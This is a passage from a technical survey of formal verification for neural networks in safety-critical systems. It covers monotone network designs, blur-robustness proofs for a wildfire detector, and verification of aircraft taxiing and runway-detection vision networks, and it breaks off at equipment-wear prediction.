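The simplest method is to forbid negative weights. The function g falls after 1.5 because its second ReLU has the weight −2. If all weights are zero or positive and no activation function decreases, the output never falls when an input rises. With ReLUs, however, such a network can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it could not represent a score that rises quickly and then levels off.

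Sartor and colleagues show how to remove this restriction. They alternate ReLU, which is flat for negative x, with min(x, 0), which is flat for positive x. For example, ReLU(min(x, 0) + 1) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. They prove that four layers built this way can fit any finite set of points taken from a rising function. Plain ReLUs with only negative or zero weights can do the same.

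A second method, which *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) describes, starts with a network h whose output can change by at most λ per unit of any input. Training enforces this limit by scaling the weights. The design then adds λ times each input that should have a rising effect:

f(x) = h(x) + λ·(sum of those inputs).

The slope of h is never below −λ, so the slope of f is never below zero. The slope of g is never below −1, so λ = 1 is enough. The sum g(s) + s rises to 3 at s = 1.5 and then stays level.

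The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses this second design to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. Nolte and colleagues explain that an ordinary network rejected particles that had travelled unusually far before decaying, because some background events look similar. Those rare particles are among the most interesting to physicists, and the monotone network keeps them, though it loses a few percent of overall efficiency. The same trade-off could arise in fire detection. If very strong signals in the recordings often came from sun glint, lowering the score for them would make a detector more accurate, but a monotone detector could not do that.

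Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use monotone networks as barrier certificates for systems with up to 13,659 state variables. This task is easier than wildfire detection in one respect, because any function that meets the certificate's conditions will do, whereas a detector also has to tell fires from clutter.

One could make the fire detector's score rise with the brightness of every pixel in the second frame. A fire signal that only adds brightness could then never lower the score, whatever the background or the signal's intensity. This would establish global consistency for all such signals without any verification queries.

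Requiring that the score never fall when pixels get brighter would also ruin the detector. If a crop raises an alarm, replacing its second frame with a uniform one as bright as the original's brightest pixel makes no pixel darker, so the detector would still raise an alarm, now over a featureless warm patch. Early fires are only slightly brighter than their surroundings, so a modest overall brightening between the two frames would be enough to cause a false alarm. To recognise a point of heat, the network must be able to lower its score when the surroundings are brighter.

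A less drastic design would constrain only the direction in which a fire changes the image. One can split the second frame into the amount c of the signal t that it contains and a remainder r:

c = (b₂ + s·t)·t / (t·t).

A dot between two frames means multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Raising s raises c by the same amount and leaves r unchanged. So a network is consistent for this signal on every background if its score never falls when c alone rises, however it uses r and the first frame. Such a network can still learn to ignore a uniform warm patch, because overall brightening also changes r.

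The closest published test comes from Nolte and colleagues, who combined chest X-rays with four items of patient data to predict disease. Their network was monotone in two of the four items and unconstrained in the image. It reached 70.0 percent accuracy, compared with 66.3 percent for a network whose monotonicity was certified after training. This suggests that constraining a few inputs need not hurt accuracy, but the monotone inputs did not come from the image.

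Fire signals also vary in shape, because t depends on where the fire sits within its pixel and on the blur of the individual sensor. The design would need a separate number like c for each shape, and its guarantee would cover only those shapes and sums of them. The scaling method that trained best for Nolte and colleagues would not work in convolutional layers, so a fire detector with such layers would need a different method.

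## Wildfire detection: does the alarm survive sensor blur?

From far away, an early fire is smaller than the patch of ground that one pixel covers, so the image can't show its shape. The sensor's optics blur the fire into a spot spread over several pixels. The spread depends on where the fire sits within its pixel and on how sharply that particular sensor focuses, which varies between units of the same model because of small manufacturing differences.

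Refaeli and colleagues checked whether the detector still raises the alarm for every such position and amount of blur. The verifier proved that it does for 548 recorded backgrounds, disproved it for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251.

### How a point of heat becomes a patch

Suppose that a sensor turns a point of heat into a bell-shaped spot with a standard deviation of σ pixels. This is a common approximation and not the manufacturer's own formula, but it shows the size of the effect. The central pixel then receives the following shares of the fire's energy:

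| Position of the fire | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the pixel | 62% | 35% |
| Corner of the pixel | 24% | 20% |

With the blurrier unit and a fire at the corner of a pixel, the fire has to be three times as strong to make the central pixel as bright as in the best case. In all four cases, more than 99.9 percent of the fire's energy still falls within the surrounding 5 × 5 pixels, the size of the patch that the verification queries use. But a detector that relies on one bright pixel could miss a fire whose energy is split evenly among four pixels.

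Verification work usually models blur by altering a recorded image. *DeepCert* (2021), for example, models an out-of-focus or dirty lens by replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. That wouldn't work here, because the recording no longer contains the fire's position within its pixel. It would also blur the background a second time, since the lens already blurred it when the image was recorded.

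The veriFIRE queries blur only the planted fire. One drawback is that the background keeps the blur of the sensor unit that recorded it, so a query about a blurrier unit combines a blurred fire with a background sharper than that unit would record.

### The property

Four numbers describe the planted fire: its offsets x and y from the centre of the middle pixel, the blur σ, and the intensity I. For a background b, the property is

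f(b + patch(x, y, σ, I)) ≥ τ

for every x and y between −0.5 and 0.5, every σ in a range Σ, and every I between I₀ and I₁. The patch changes only the second frame. The offsets cover the whole middle pixel, so the property says nothing about a fire that the first network has placed a full pixel off centre.

The team sets the alarm threshold τ from flights without fires. This choice matters because a detector that always gave a high score would satisfy the blur property but fail the false-alarm requirement.

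Once τ is fixed, the minimum intensity I₀ determines how demanding the property is. It can't be close to zero, or the network would have to score the background alone at almost τ. Raising I₀ makes the property easier to satisfy and usually easier to prove, but the proof then covers fewer early fires. Refaeli and colleagues keep I₀, I₁ and Σ confidential, so outsiders can't tell how weak a fire the proofs cover.

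A proof of this property gives clients more than a proof of the intensity property because it guarantees the alarm itself for every fire in the range and every unit whose blur lies in Σ. Test flights with one unit would cover only one value of σ.

### Replacing the optics with a network

The sensor's manufacturer supplies a formula ψ(x, y, σ) for the patch, which the team multiplies by I. Refaeli and colleagues considered the formula's nonlinear operations hard for current verifiers to handle, so they trained a small surrogate network, B, to imitate the formula. B takes x, y, σ and I as inputs, passes them through layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, and outputs the 25 pixel values. It has 18,521 parameters, about a fifth of the detector's 92,481.

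For training, the team sampled values of the four parameters and calculated the exact patches. A fixed layer like the one in the intensity queries joins B to the detector by adding the 25 values to the middle of the second frame. The combined network has four inputs and one output, the score.

Verifiers may now be able to process the formula directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division, squares, square roots and exponentials among the operations that α,β-CROWN accepts. If ψ consists of such operations, a developer could put it into the query without a surrogate. That would remove the surrogate's error but might not save time, because the verifier also has to compute linear bounds for each of these operations.

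Even if ψ contains something the tool doesn't accept, the multiplication by I could still be exact. B would then only have to imitate ψ, which has three inputs. The gap between the linear bounds on a product is proportional to the product of the two factors' range widths, so halving both widths would cut the gap to a quarter.

### What the verifier decided

Each query had one graphics processor and a limit of four hours.

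| Outcome | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27.3% | 8,014 s |
| Refuted | 212 | 10.5% | 43.5 s |
| Unresolved | 1,251 | 62.2% | over 14,400 s |

The paper's description of the set-up gives a subset of 1,698 backgrounds, but its results section gives a total of 2,011. The three outcomes add up to 2,011, and the published average time also fits that total. If 1,698 is correct and only the unresolved count is wrong among the three outcomes, then 938 queries, or 55 percent, were unresolved.

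That published average, 2,188 seconds over all queries, is misleading because it counts every unresolved query as taking no time:

(212 × 43.5 + 548 × 8,014 + 1,251 × 0) / 2,011 ≈ 2,188 s.

Charging each unresolved query the four hours that it used gives

(212 × 43.5 + 548 × 8,014 + 1,251 × 14,400) / 2,011 ≈ 11,100 s,

or just over three hours per query. The whole set took about 6,200 hours on graphics processors, compared with 126 hours on ordinary processors for the intensity queries. Deciding every query would take longer still, since the unresolved ones had not finished when the limit stopped them.

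Refutations were quick, probably because the tool looks for counterexamples first. Li and colleagues write that a typical run of α,β-CROWN starts by following the gradient of the score downhill from many starting points. The tool calculates bounds and starts splitting the problem only if this search fails, and it keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller pieces. If the team used this order, hours of such searching had found no counterexamples for the unresolved queries. That makes it more likely that the property holds for many of them, but it doesn't prove it for any.

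The share of backgrounds on which the detector can miss a fire is therefore between 11 and 73 percent. Among the decided queries it is 28 percent, which probably overstates the problem because finding a violation is faster than proving that none exists.

Each refutation describes a missed alarm, at least if the surrogate is accurate. This makes it more serious than a refutation of the intensity property, where the score may fall but stay above τ. It also gives four numbers that an engineer can interpret, which might describe a weak fire near the corner of a pixel in front of a blurry unit. The engineer can put these numbers into the manufacturer's formula and run the detector on the exact patch to see whether the alarm really fails. Refaeli and colleagues don't report such a check.

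### Why four inputs take so much longer than one

Suppose the verifier has to split each input's range into tenths before its bounds are tight enough. That makes 10 pieces with one input and 10,000 with four. These figures are a worst case, because the verifier doesn't need equally small pieces everywhere, but they explain why adding three inputs can increase the running time from minutes to hours.

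The alternative, splitting on ReLUs, scales better for image classifiers, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). The blur queries are an awkward case because they have few inputs but involve an image network.

The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, because α,β-CROWN decided all 60 queries about a taxiing controller in the 2025 verifier competition, and that controller also has four inputs and has more parameters. The detector's size isn't the obvious cause either, since the patch covers only 25 pixels and can change at most 3,136 of the 33,856 values in the first layer.

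As x goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the fire moves from one edge of the pixel to the other, causing a large shift of energy between neighbouring pixels. The surrogate B makes blur queries harder still, because the range must pass through its three hidden layers before reaching the detector, and each undecided ReLU loosens the bounds. Intensity queries avoid this because their extra layer is linear and passes the exact range of every pixel to the detector.

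Varying only I, with x, y and σ fixed, could separate these effects, because the query would still contain B but have a single input. Fast results would suggest that the number of inputs is the main problem, while slow results would suggest that the surrogate is.

### Cutting the parameter box into pieces

A developer can divide the four-dimensional box into smaller boxes and give each to a separate machine. This shortens the wait and produces partial results, though it doesn't by itself reduce the total work, because the verifier can already split inputs. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) used a similar scheme to check how closely a network predicts the path of a simple system. The network failed for some inputs, but they could certify it on 99.03 percent of the input region. For a wildfire background that is now "unresolved",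 a developer might be able to report that the alarm is guaranteed except for the weakest fires seen by the blurriest sensor units.

The choice of which input to split also matters. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The first cuts the longest side of the box, but in a blur query the longest side depends on the units of measurement. If the intensity ranges over 400 units and σ over 0.3 pixels, this rule would cut the intensity repeatedly, even when σ affects the score far more.

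The second rule multiplies the length of each side by the slope of the linear bound in that direction, then cuts the side with the larger product. With invented slopes of 0.002 for intensity and 6 for σ, the products are 0.8 and 1.8, so the rule cuts σ first. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule, though it doesn't always help.

Other work tries to improve the search. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which ReLU to split next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* changes the order in which the verifier visits the pieces. A better order can help the verifier find a counterexample sooner, but it helps less when the property holds, because the verifier then has to check every piece.

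The intensity property offers a more direct saving. If a stronger fire never scored lower, the blur property would only need checking at the lowest intensity, I₀, because every stronger fire would score at least as high. That leaves three inputs, or 1,000 pieces instead of 10,000 in the example above. The present detector fails the intensity property too often for this, but a detector that was monotone by design could use the shortcut on every background. (The surrogate must not spoil this by getting the effect of I slightly wrong, which is another reason to multiply by I exactly.)

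### Making the detector easier to verify

A smaller detector would have fewer undecided ReLUs, but it might also miss more fires. Refaeli and colleagues warn that industrial networks are often larger than theirs, so some developers may not be able to shrink their networks.

Training can also make a network easier to verify without making it smaller. Consider the function

h(s) = ReLU(s) − w·ReLU(s − 1.5)

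for s between 1 and 2, with an alarm threshold of 0.8. For every w from 0 to 2, the lowest value of h is 1, so the alarm is always on. Interval arithmetic, however, gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.5w, which reaches 0.8 only if w is at most 0.4. Ordinary training looks at the scores, sees that they are all high enough, and has no reason to change w. Training that also penalises a low bound pushes w down until the proof succeeds.

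The same can work for large networks because, as Li and colleagues explain, the bound calculation in α,β-CROWN is differentiable. Training can therefore adjust each weight according to its effect on the bound. For the fire detector, the penalty would apply whenever the guaranteed score over a box of fire parameters fell below τ.

The drawback is that with w at 0.4, h can no longer fall after s = 1.5, as it does when w is 2. If the training examples contained such a fall, the network would fit them less well. A fire detector trained this way might find it harder to reject clutter that resembles a blurred fire, so its false-alarm rate would need measuring again. Refaeli and colleagues list improved architectures and verification workflows as ongoing work, but they don't report results for a detector trained to be verifiable.

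### Is the surrogate accurate enough?

The 548 proofs concern the detector joined to B, not to the manufacturer's formula. Refaeli and colleagues checked B on the training samples and a separate validation set. The error was below the sensor's noise floor in both, and they conclude that it is negligible.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a low error on samples doesn't limit the error between them, which is the very reason for verifying the detector. The network that Mathiesen and colleagues certified on 99.03 percent of its region had a mean squared error of only 0.002 on its validation set, yet they found inputs where it was off by more than 0.1. (The example is less dramatic than it sounds. A mean squared error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, so 0.1 is only a little over twice that.)

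Second, an error smaller than the noise can still change the result. A query counts as proved even if the lowest score is barely above τ, in which case a tiny change to the patch could push the score below τ. Noise also tends to cancel out across pixels, while the surrogate's error may not. If independent noise of size e affects 25 pixels, their sum typically varies by 5e. If B makes all 25 pixels too bright by e, their sum is off by 25e.

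If the error in B makes a fire look too bright, the verifier may prove that the alarm will sound when, with the real sensor, it would not. If the error makes the fire look too faint, the verifier may report a counterexample that wouldn't occur with the real sensor. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the surrogate.

### Proving a bound on the surrogate's error

Mathiesen and colleagues show how to find such a bound. They divide the input region into boxes and replace the exact formula in each box with a linear approximation plus a margin guaranteed to cover its error. A verifier then checks whether the network can differ from the formula by more than a chosen limit. If it finds an input that appears to violate the limit, they test that input on the exact formula. If the violation is real, the limit does not hold. Otherwise, the approximation was too rough, so they split the box and try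 again.

Linear approximations need far fewer boxes than a cruder method that uses only a limit L on how fast the formula can change. For example, if all four inputs run from 0 to 1, the margin is 0.005 and L = 1, the cruder method needs 100 million boxes, because each can be at most 0.01 wide. If the formula's curvature is also at most 1, linear approximations allow boxes 0.1 wide, so 10,000 are enough.

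B looks small enough for this method. Mathiesen and colleagues certified a network with three layers of 64 units and seven inputs in 95 seconds on a desktop processor. B has one wider layer and 25 outputs, each needing its own check, but only four inputs. Another case in the same paper took 89 hours, but the reference there was itself a network with 4.2 million parameters, and the blur formula should be far simpler.

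### Adding the error to the query

Suppose this produces a bound e on the error of each pixel. The exact patch then equals B's output plus 25 corrections, each between −e and e. If the query includes these corrections as inputs, it asks whether

f(b + B(x, y, σ, I) + d) ≥ τ

for all allowed fire parameters and all corrections d. (As before, the patch and the corrections apply only to the middle of the second frame.) A proof covers the manufacturer's formula, because the exact patch is always among the patches that the verifier considered.

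The query now has 29 inputs instead of 4. Halving all of them once would produce 537 million pieces instead of 16, but the verifier has little reason to split the corrections because their ranges are so small. It can leave them whole and subtract their worst combined effect from the bound. If the linear lower bound on the score has a slope of 0.8 for each pixel and e is 0.01, the loss is

25 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.2.

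A background whose lowest score is 0.3 above τ could still pass, though the verifier would need tighter bounds to prove it, while one with a margin of 0.1 probably could not. The main effect of blur is therefore likely to be smaller margins, which lead to more splitting and more timeouts when most queries already time out. Some of the 548 proofs might no longer hold.

The allowance also includes patches that the real optics never produce, such as ones with neighbouring pixels wrong in opposite directions. A counterexample therefore needs checking against the exact formula before it counts as a missed alarm. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that the bound can differ from box to box and from output to output. This would help here because the outer pixels of the patch receive little energy, so B may be much more accurate there than in the middle.

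A developer could also set the permitted error first. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this for a network that imitates a conventional controller. It designs the controller to tolerate a fixed error, then selects data and trains the network to stay within that error. For the fire detector, the developer would first find how large e can be before the proof fails for too many backgrounds. The surrogate would then have to meet that limit, regardless of the sensor's noise floor.

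## Cameras for taxiing and landing

The wildfire queries start from a recorded background and change it with a formula for the fire. A camera that guides an aircraft has no fixed background. Its view changes whenever the aircraft moves, and also with clouds, skid marks and wet tarmac. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method exists for mathematically describing all the images such a system might receive.

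Giving each pixel a range of allowed values doesn't solve the problem. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels has about 10^308 possible versions, and nearly all of them look like static. If paint has a brightness of 1 and tarmac 0.2, a sideways move that shifts the painted line by one pixel changes the pixels at the line's edges by 0.8. A query that lets every pixel change by 0.8 includes this view, but also a taxiway with no line or with the line somewhere else. The correct estimate of the aircraft's position differs between these images, so no useful network could give the same answer for all of them. With a much lower limit the query makes sense, but it covers only views from practically the same spot.

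### Boeing's networks and pixel noise

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues ran queries with low limits on a Boeing network that recognises obstacles. The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels, or 195,075 numbers. Boeing trained it only on vehicles and people. It reports a novel object if neither class scores high enough, which Boeing tested with pictures of aeroplanes. Its false alarm rate was 20 percent and its overall error rate was 30 percent.

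The team ran Venus on 20 images that the network classified correctly, with a time limit of two hours per query. Venus is a complete verifier that translates a query into a mixed integer program.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These limits are very low. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an 8-bit camera has steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The limits in the first two rows are smaller than one step, so they cover no image the camera could deliver except the recorded one, unless earlier processing produces values in between. The limit of 0.01 allows changes of up to two steps, and Venus found failures at that limit for half the images. In one of them, the network mistook a vehicle for a novel object.

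The second Boeing network predicts, without a camera, whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. Its eight inputs describe the position, heading and speed of each. The aircraft abandons the landing if the predicted probability is above 0.75. Venus doesn't support the sigmoid function that produces this probability, so Kouvaros and colleagues compared the sigmoid's input with ln 3 (about 1.10), which is equivalent to comparing the probability with 0.75.

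Venus decided every query about this network in under a second. For 50 situations without a collision, it proved that changing each input by up to 1.5 never triggers a false rejection. Of the 50 queries about situations with a collision, it proved 45 at the same limit and refuted 5. Kouvaros and colleagues point out that some of these refutations may reflect correct behaviour, because a slower vehicle might not cause a collision.

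### Brightness and contrast

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) checked an Airbus prototype against changes in the brightness of a whole image. One number describes such a change, however many pixels the image has. The prototype is a neural network that sorts greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, taken from videos of 400 flights, into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

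For a recorded image x′, the two changes are

brightness: x = x′ + b,
contrast: x = μ + c(x′ − μ),

where μ is a fixed average brightness. An extra layer in front of the network computes x from b or c, much like the intensity layer in the fire detector. The brightness layer can also let each pixel of x′ vary, so one query can combine brightness with noise. The contrast layer can't, because c would then multiply another variable, which most verifiers don't accept.

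Elboher and colleagues tested 5 levels of noise and 6 of brightness around each image. A counterexample at one level remains a counterexample at every higher level, and a proof also holds at every lower level. The verifier, Marabou, therefore only had to find the border between proved and refuted combinations, which avoided 59 percent of the queries.

Elboher and colleagues found the classifier considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They call this reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. The brightness result follows partly from the definitions. Noise of up to 0.1 per pixel includes the case in which every pixel rises by 0.1, so no network can be more robust to noise than to a brightness change of the same size.

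A runway detector outputs a box around the runway, so verifying it requires measuring how far the box moves. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Under a brightness change of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half a step of an 8-bit camera, the lowest score that the method could guarantee along one landing approach was 0.34. For comparison, two equal boxes score one third when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The network was a toy model, and its boxes were least stable far from the runway. The guarantee comes from bound propagation, so the real boxes may move less than the bound allows.

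### Moving the camera

The changes that matter most on an approach are in the aircraft's position and attitude. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) includes these changes directly in the verification query. The method uses the fact that two pictures of a flat surface from different viewpoints are related by a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight. A runway is flat enough for this to be a reasonable model.

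If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, for example, a pixel that lies a columns from the centre of the new image takes its value from the column

f · tan(arctan(a/f) + ψ)

of the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a turn of 1° moves the source of the central pixel by about 17 columns. Its brightness rises and falls along the way as it passes over paint and tarmac, and a verifier needs straight lines that enclose this curve.

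Durand and colleagues fit such a line to samples of the curve, then shift it so that it is guaranteed to stay on the correct side of the curve. Suppose the samples are 0.1° apart and a lower line exceeds the curve by at most 0.01 at any of them. Every point in between is within 0.05° of a sample, so if the gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree, the line exceeds the curve by at most 0.02 anywhere. Lowering the line by 0.02 therefore makes it a sound lower bound. The team repeats this for every pixel and passes the lines to an extended version of Venus.

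Durand and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects whether the runway is visible, which would help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The network was trained on LARD, a public collection of runway images from landing approaches. The verifier certified 16 percent of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1 percent for rotations of up to 1°. Durand and colleagues don't separate the remaining queries into refuted and unresolved ones, so these figures don't show how often the network fails.

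The 10-centimetre result is the more worrying of the two. For a camera with f = 1,000 and a runway one kilometre away, moving 10 centimetres sideways shifts the runway by only a tenth of a pixel. An airliner on approach travels 10 centimetres in about 1.5 milliseconds. But the network had not been trained for robustness, and results on simpler images suggest that certification may be feasible at least for small rotations. On a standard test with handwritten digits, the method certified 76 percent of images for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25 percent for up to 5°, and none for 10°.

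The flat-surface model does not cover objects that rise above the ground, such as trees or another aircraft on the runway, because they shift against the background when the camera changes position. If the camera only rotates, the formula holds for scenes of any shape.

The choice of images also limits what such results establish about landing, because proofs about variations on these images don't cover conditions missing from the collection. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which extends the collection, notes that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail.

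### A generator in place of the camera

All of these proofs start from a recorded image and concern a single output. For taxiing, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, removed both limits by training a second network to imitate the camera. (This is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

The aircraft is a simulated Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing, rolling down a runway at 5 metres per second. Software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a simple rule turns these into a steering angle:

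φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

This is the same task as that of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for following the centreline, but the network is much smaller.

The imitation camera is a generator that takes p, θ and two extra numbers, called latent variables, and outputs an image. During training, the latent variables come to represent differences between images with the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, against a second network trained to distinguish its images from the originals. They then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the generator, because verifiers work best on plain ReLU layers.

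Joining the copy to the controller gives a network with 4 inputs instead of 128. The taxiing controller in the 2025 verifier competition has a generator in front for the same reason. Katz and colleagues divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering command in each cell across all values of the latent variables. They could then use these commands to follow the aircraft from cell to cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with HorizontalCAS.

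The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline, from almost any starting position as long as its heading error is fairly small. It was inconclusive for aircraft starting near the edge and pointing outwards, where there is probably no time to turn. From any start on the runway with a heading error under 10°, the aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

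The proof does not depend on how often each kind of image occurs. It allows the latent variables to take their worst values at every step, so it covers any sequence of images the generator can produce.

A later study, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), verifies several steps at once to reduce the overestimation that builds up when an analysis treats each step separately. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the original method could not prove the taxiing system safe at 3 seconds. The new method also failed when it verified one step at a time, but it succeeded when it verified two steps together.

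### When the generator leaves something out

Suppose that one pixel has the brightness 0.5 + 0.1p + m, where p is the aircraft's position in metres and m is the effect of marks on the tarmac. A controller estimates p by subtracting 0.5 from the brightness and multiplying by ten, so its error is 10m metres. If m ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the error can reach 2 metres. If the generator has learned only marks between −0.05 and 0.05, a verifier will correctly prove that the error never exceeds 0.5 metres on the generator's images, but the proof will not reveal that the generator omits stronger marks.

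Katz and colleagues encountered this kind of gap when one version of their simplified generator produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, a common failure known as mode collapse. Any proof based on it would not have covered images with a dash. A generator that produces too many images is less dangerous, because it can only cause false alarms or an inconclusive result.

To detect gaps, they used a verifier to find, for each of the 10,000 training images, the closest image that the generator can produce. They measured closeness as Euclidean distance, on which turning one black pixel white counts as 1. The version with mode collapse did clearly worse than the one they chose. This check has two weaknesses:

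- A small distance is not zero. The controller could still behave differently on the real image than on its generated neighbour.
- The comparison only includes conditions in the training images. Those came from a simulator and one stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

They also restricted the latent variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, instead of −1 to 1, because the generator often produced odd artefacts near the limits. The proof therefore does not cover 36 percent of the original latent square. The distances to the training images hardly changed, which suggests that the excluded region contributed little.

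An error allowance on each pixel, like the one for the blur surrogate, could address the first weakness. Katz and colleagues propose combining noise with generated variation but don't report results. The allowance would add 128 inputs to the query and would have to be large enough to cover images that nobody has recorded yet.

The choice between pixel noise, physical parameters and a generator therefore involves a trade between how much a proof covers and how much it assumes:

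| Input set | What a proof covers | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Every image within a small distance of one recorded image | Real changes of view or weather usually fall outside |
| Physical parameters | Every brightness, contrast or camera position in a range, for one recorded scene | The formula leaves out effects such as shadows or raised objects |
| Learned generator | Every aircraft position in a range, and every appearance that the generator can produce | Real images that the generator cannot produce |

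An engineer can check a formula for camera position against the laws of optics but has no comparable way to check a generator, so proofs that rely on a generator depend on the sample of images used to train and test it.

### Measured errors in place of images

TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has 24 layers. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong, and analysed the rest of the system exactly. They did not try to prove anything about the network's response to an image.

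Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions. The team sorted distance from the centreline into five bands and heading into three, and counted how often TaxiNet chose each band. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

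TaxiNet therefore recognises a straight heading with a probability of 4,748/7,035, or 67.5 percent. These probabilities, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. The program PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35°. For 30 steps this takes less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the size of the network.

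The first few steps are short enough to work out by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and heading straight should keep going straight. With the measured errors, the controller does so only 61 percent of the time. It turns right in 27 percent of cases and left in 12 percent. After a mistaken right turn, it has a 20 percent chance of going straight on instead of correcting, and then a 17 percent chance of doing the same again, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Multiplying these gives

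0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 0.009,

or nearly 1 percent after only three steps. The motion model is coarse, since a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next band, so this figure describes the model better than any real aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a monitor that discards doubtful images, which lowered the risk.

The result is a probability rather than a guarantee, and it depends on the counts. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. But zero errors in 2,101 independent trials would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but the computation became too slow when the setting exceeded four steps.

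They assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The Markov chain also draws each new image independently, so a wrong estimate at one step doesn't make another more likely at the next. On a real taxiway, successive images share the same light and wet patches, so errors can persist.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated TaxiNet's bright images from its dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly in 91 percent of the bright images but 54 percent of the dark ones. They built a Markov chain for each lighting condition and ran it for 20 steps at a time. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90 percent.

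| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next. If the separate models are accurate, the pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. An operator could use the separate results to allow the system only in good light, although even 3 percent over 40 steps would be far too high for an aircraft.

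When the order of conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a limit ε on the error probability that holds for every kind of period. The starting conditions that this limit assumes must hold again at the end of each period. The probability of an error over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever their order. For ten periods with ε at 1 percent, this upper limit is 9.6 percent.

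Splitting the data helps only with conditions that someone has thought to separate, and Watson and colleagues rely on an expert to name them. Within the "dark" images, rain or glare could still cause errors that persist from image to image. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore uses data from the place of deployment, after the safety analysis, to check whether the guarantee still holds there.

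*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies a similar statistical method, conformal prediction, to runway detectors trained on LARD. The method uses errors on held-out images to calculate how much to enlarge each predicted box so that it contains the runway with a chosen probability. It works for networks far too large for a verifier, but the probability is an average over images like the held-out ones, so the detector could still fail every time at a particular airport.

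## Predicting equipment wear and controlling industrial plant

A network that predicts wear has hundreds of inputs, compared with a collision adviser's five, but unlike a camera network's pixels, each input is a measurement that an engineer can interpret. Collins Aerospace built such a network to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Collins and EASA used it as the test case in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which published its report in April 2023.

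### What the estimator does, and what a wrong answer costs

The estimator uses readings from several sensors over a series of consecutive time steps, called the window. Ladner and colleagues explain that its estimate of remaining useful life lets maintenance crews inspect, lubricate or replace a part when its condition requires it, instead of on a fixed schedule.

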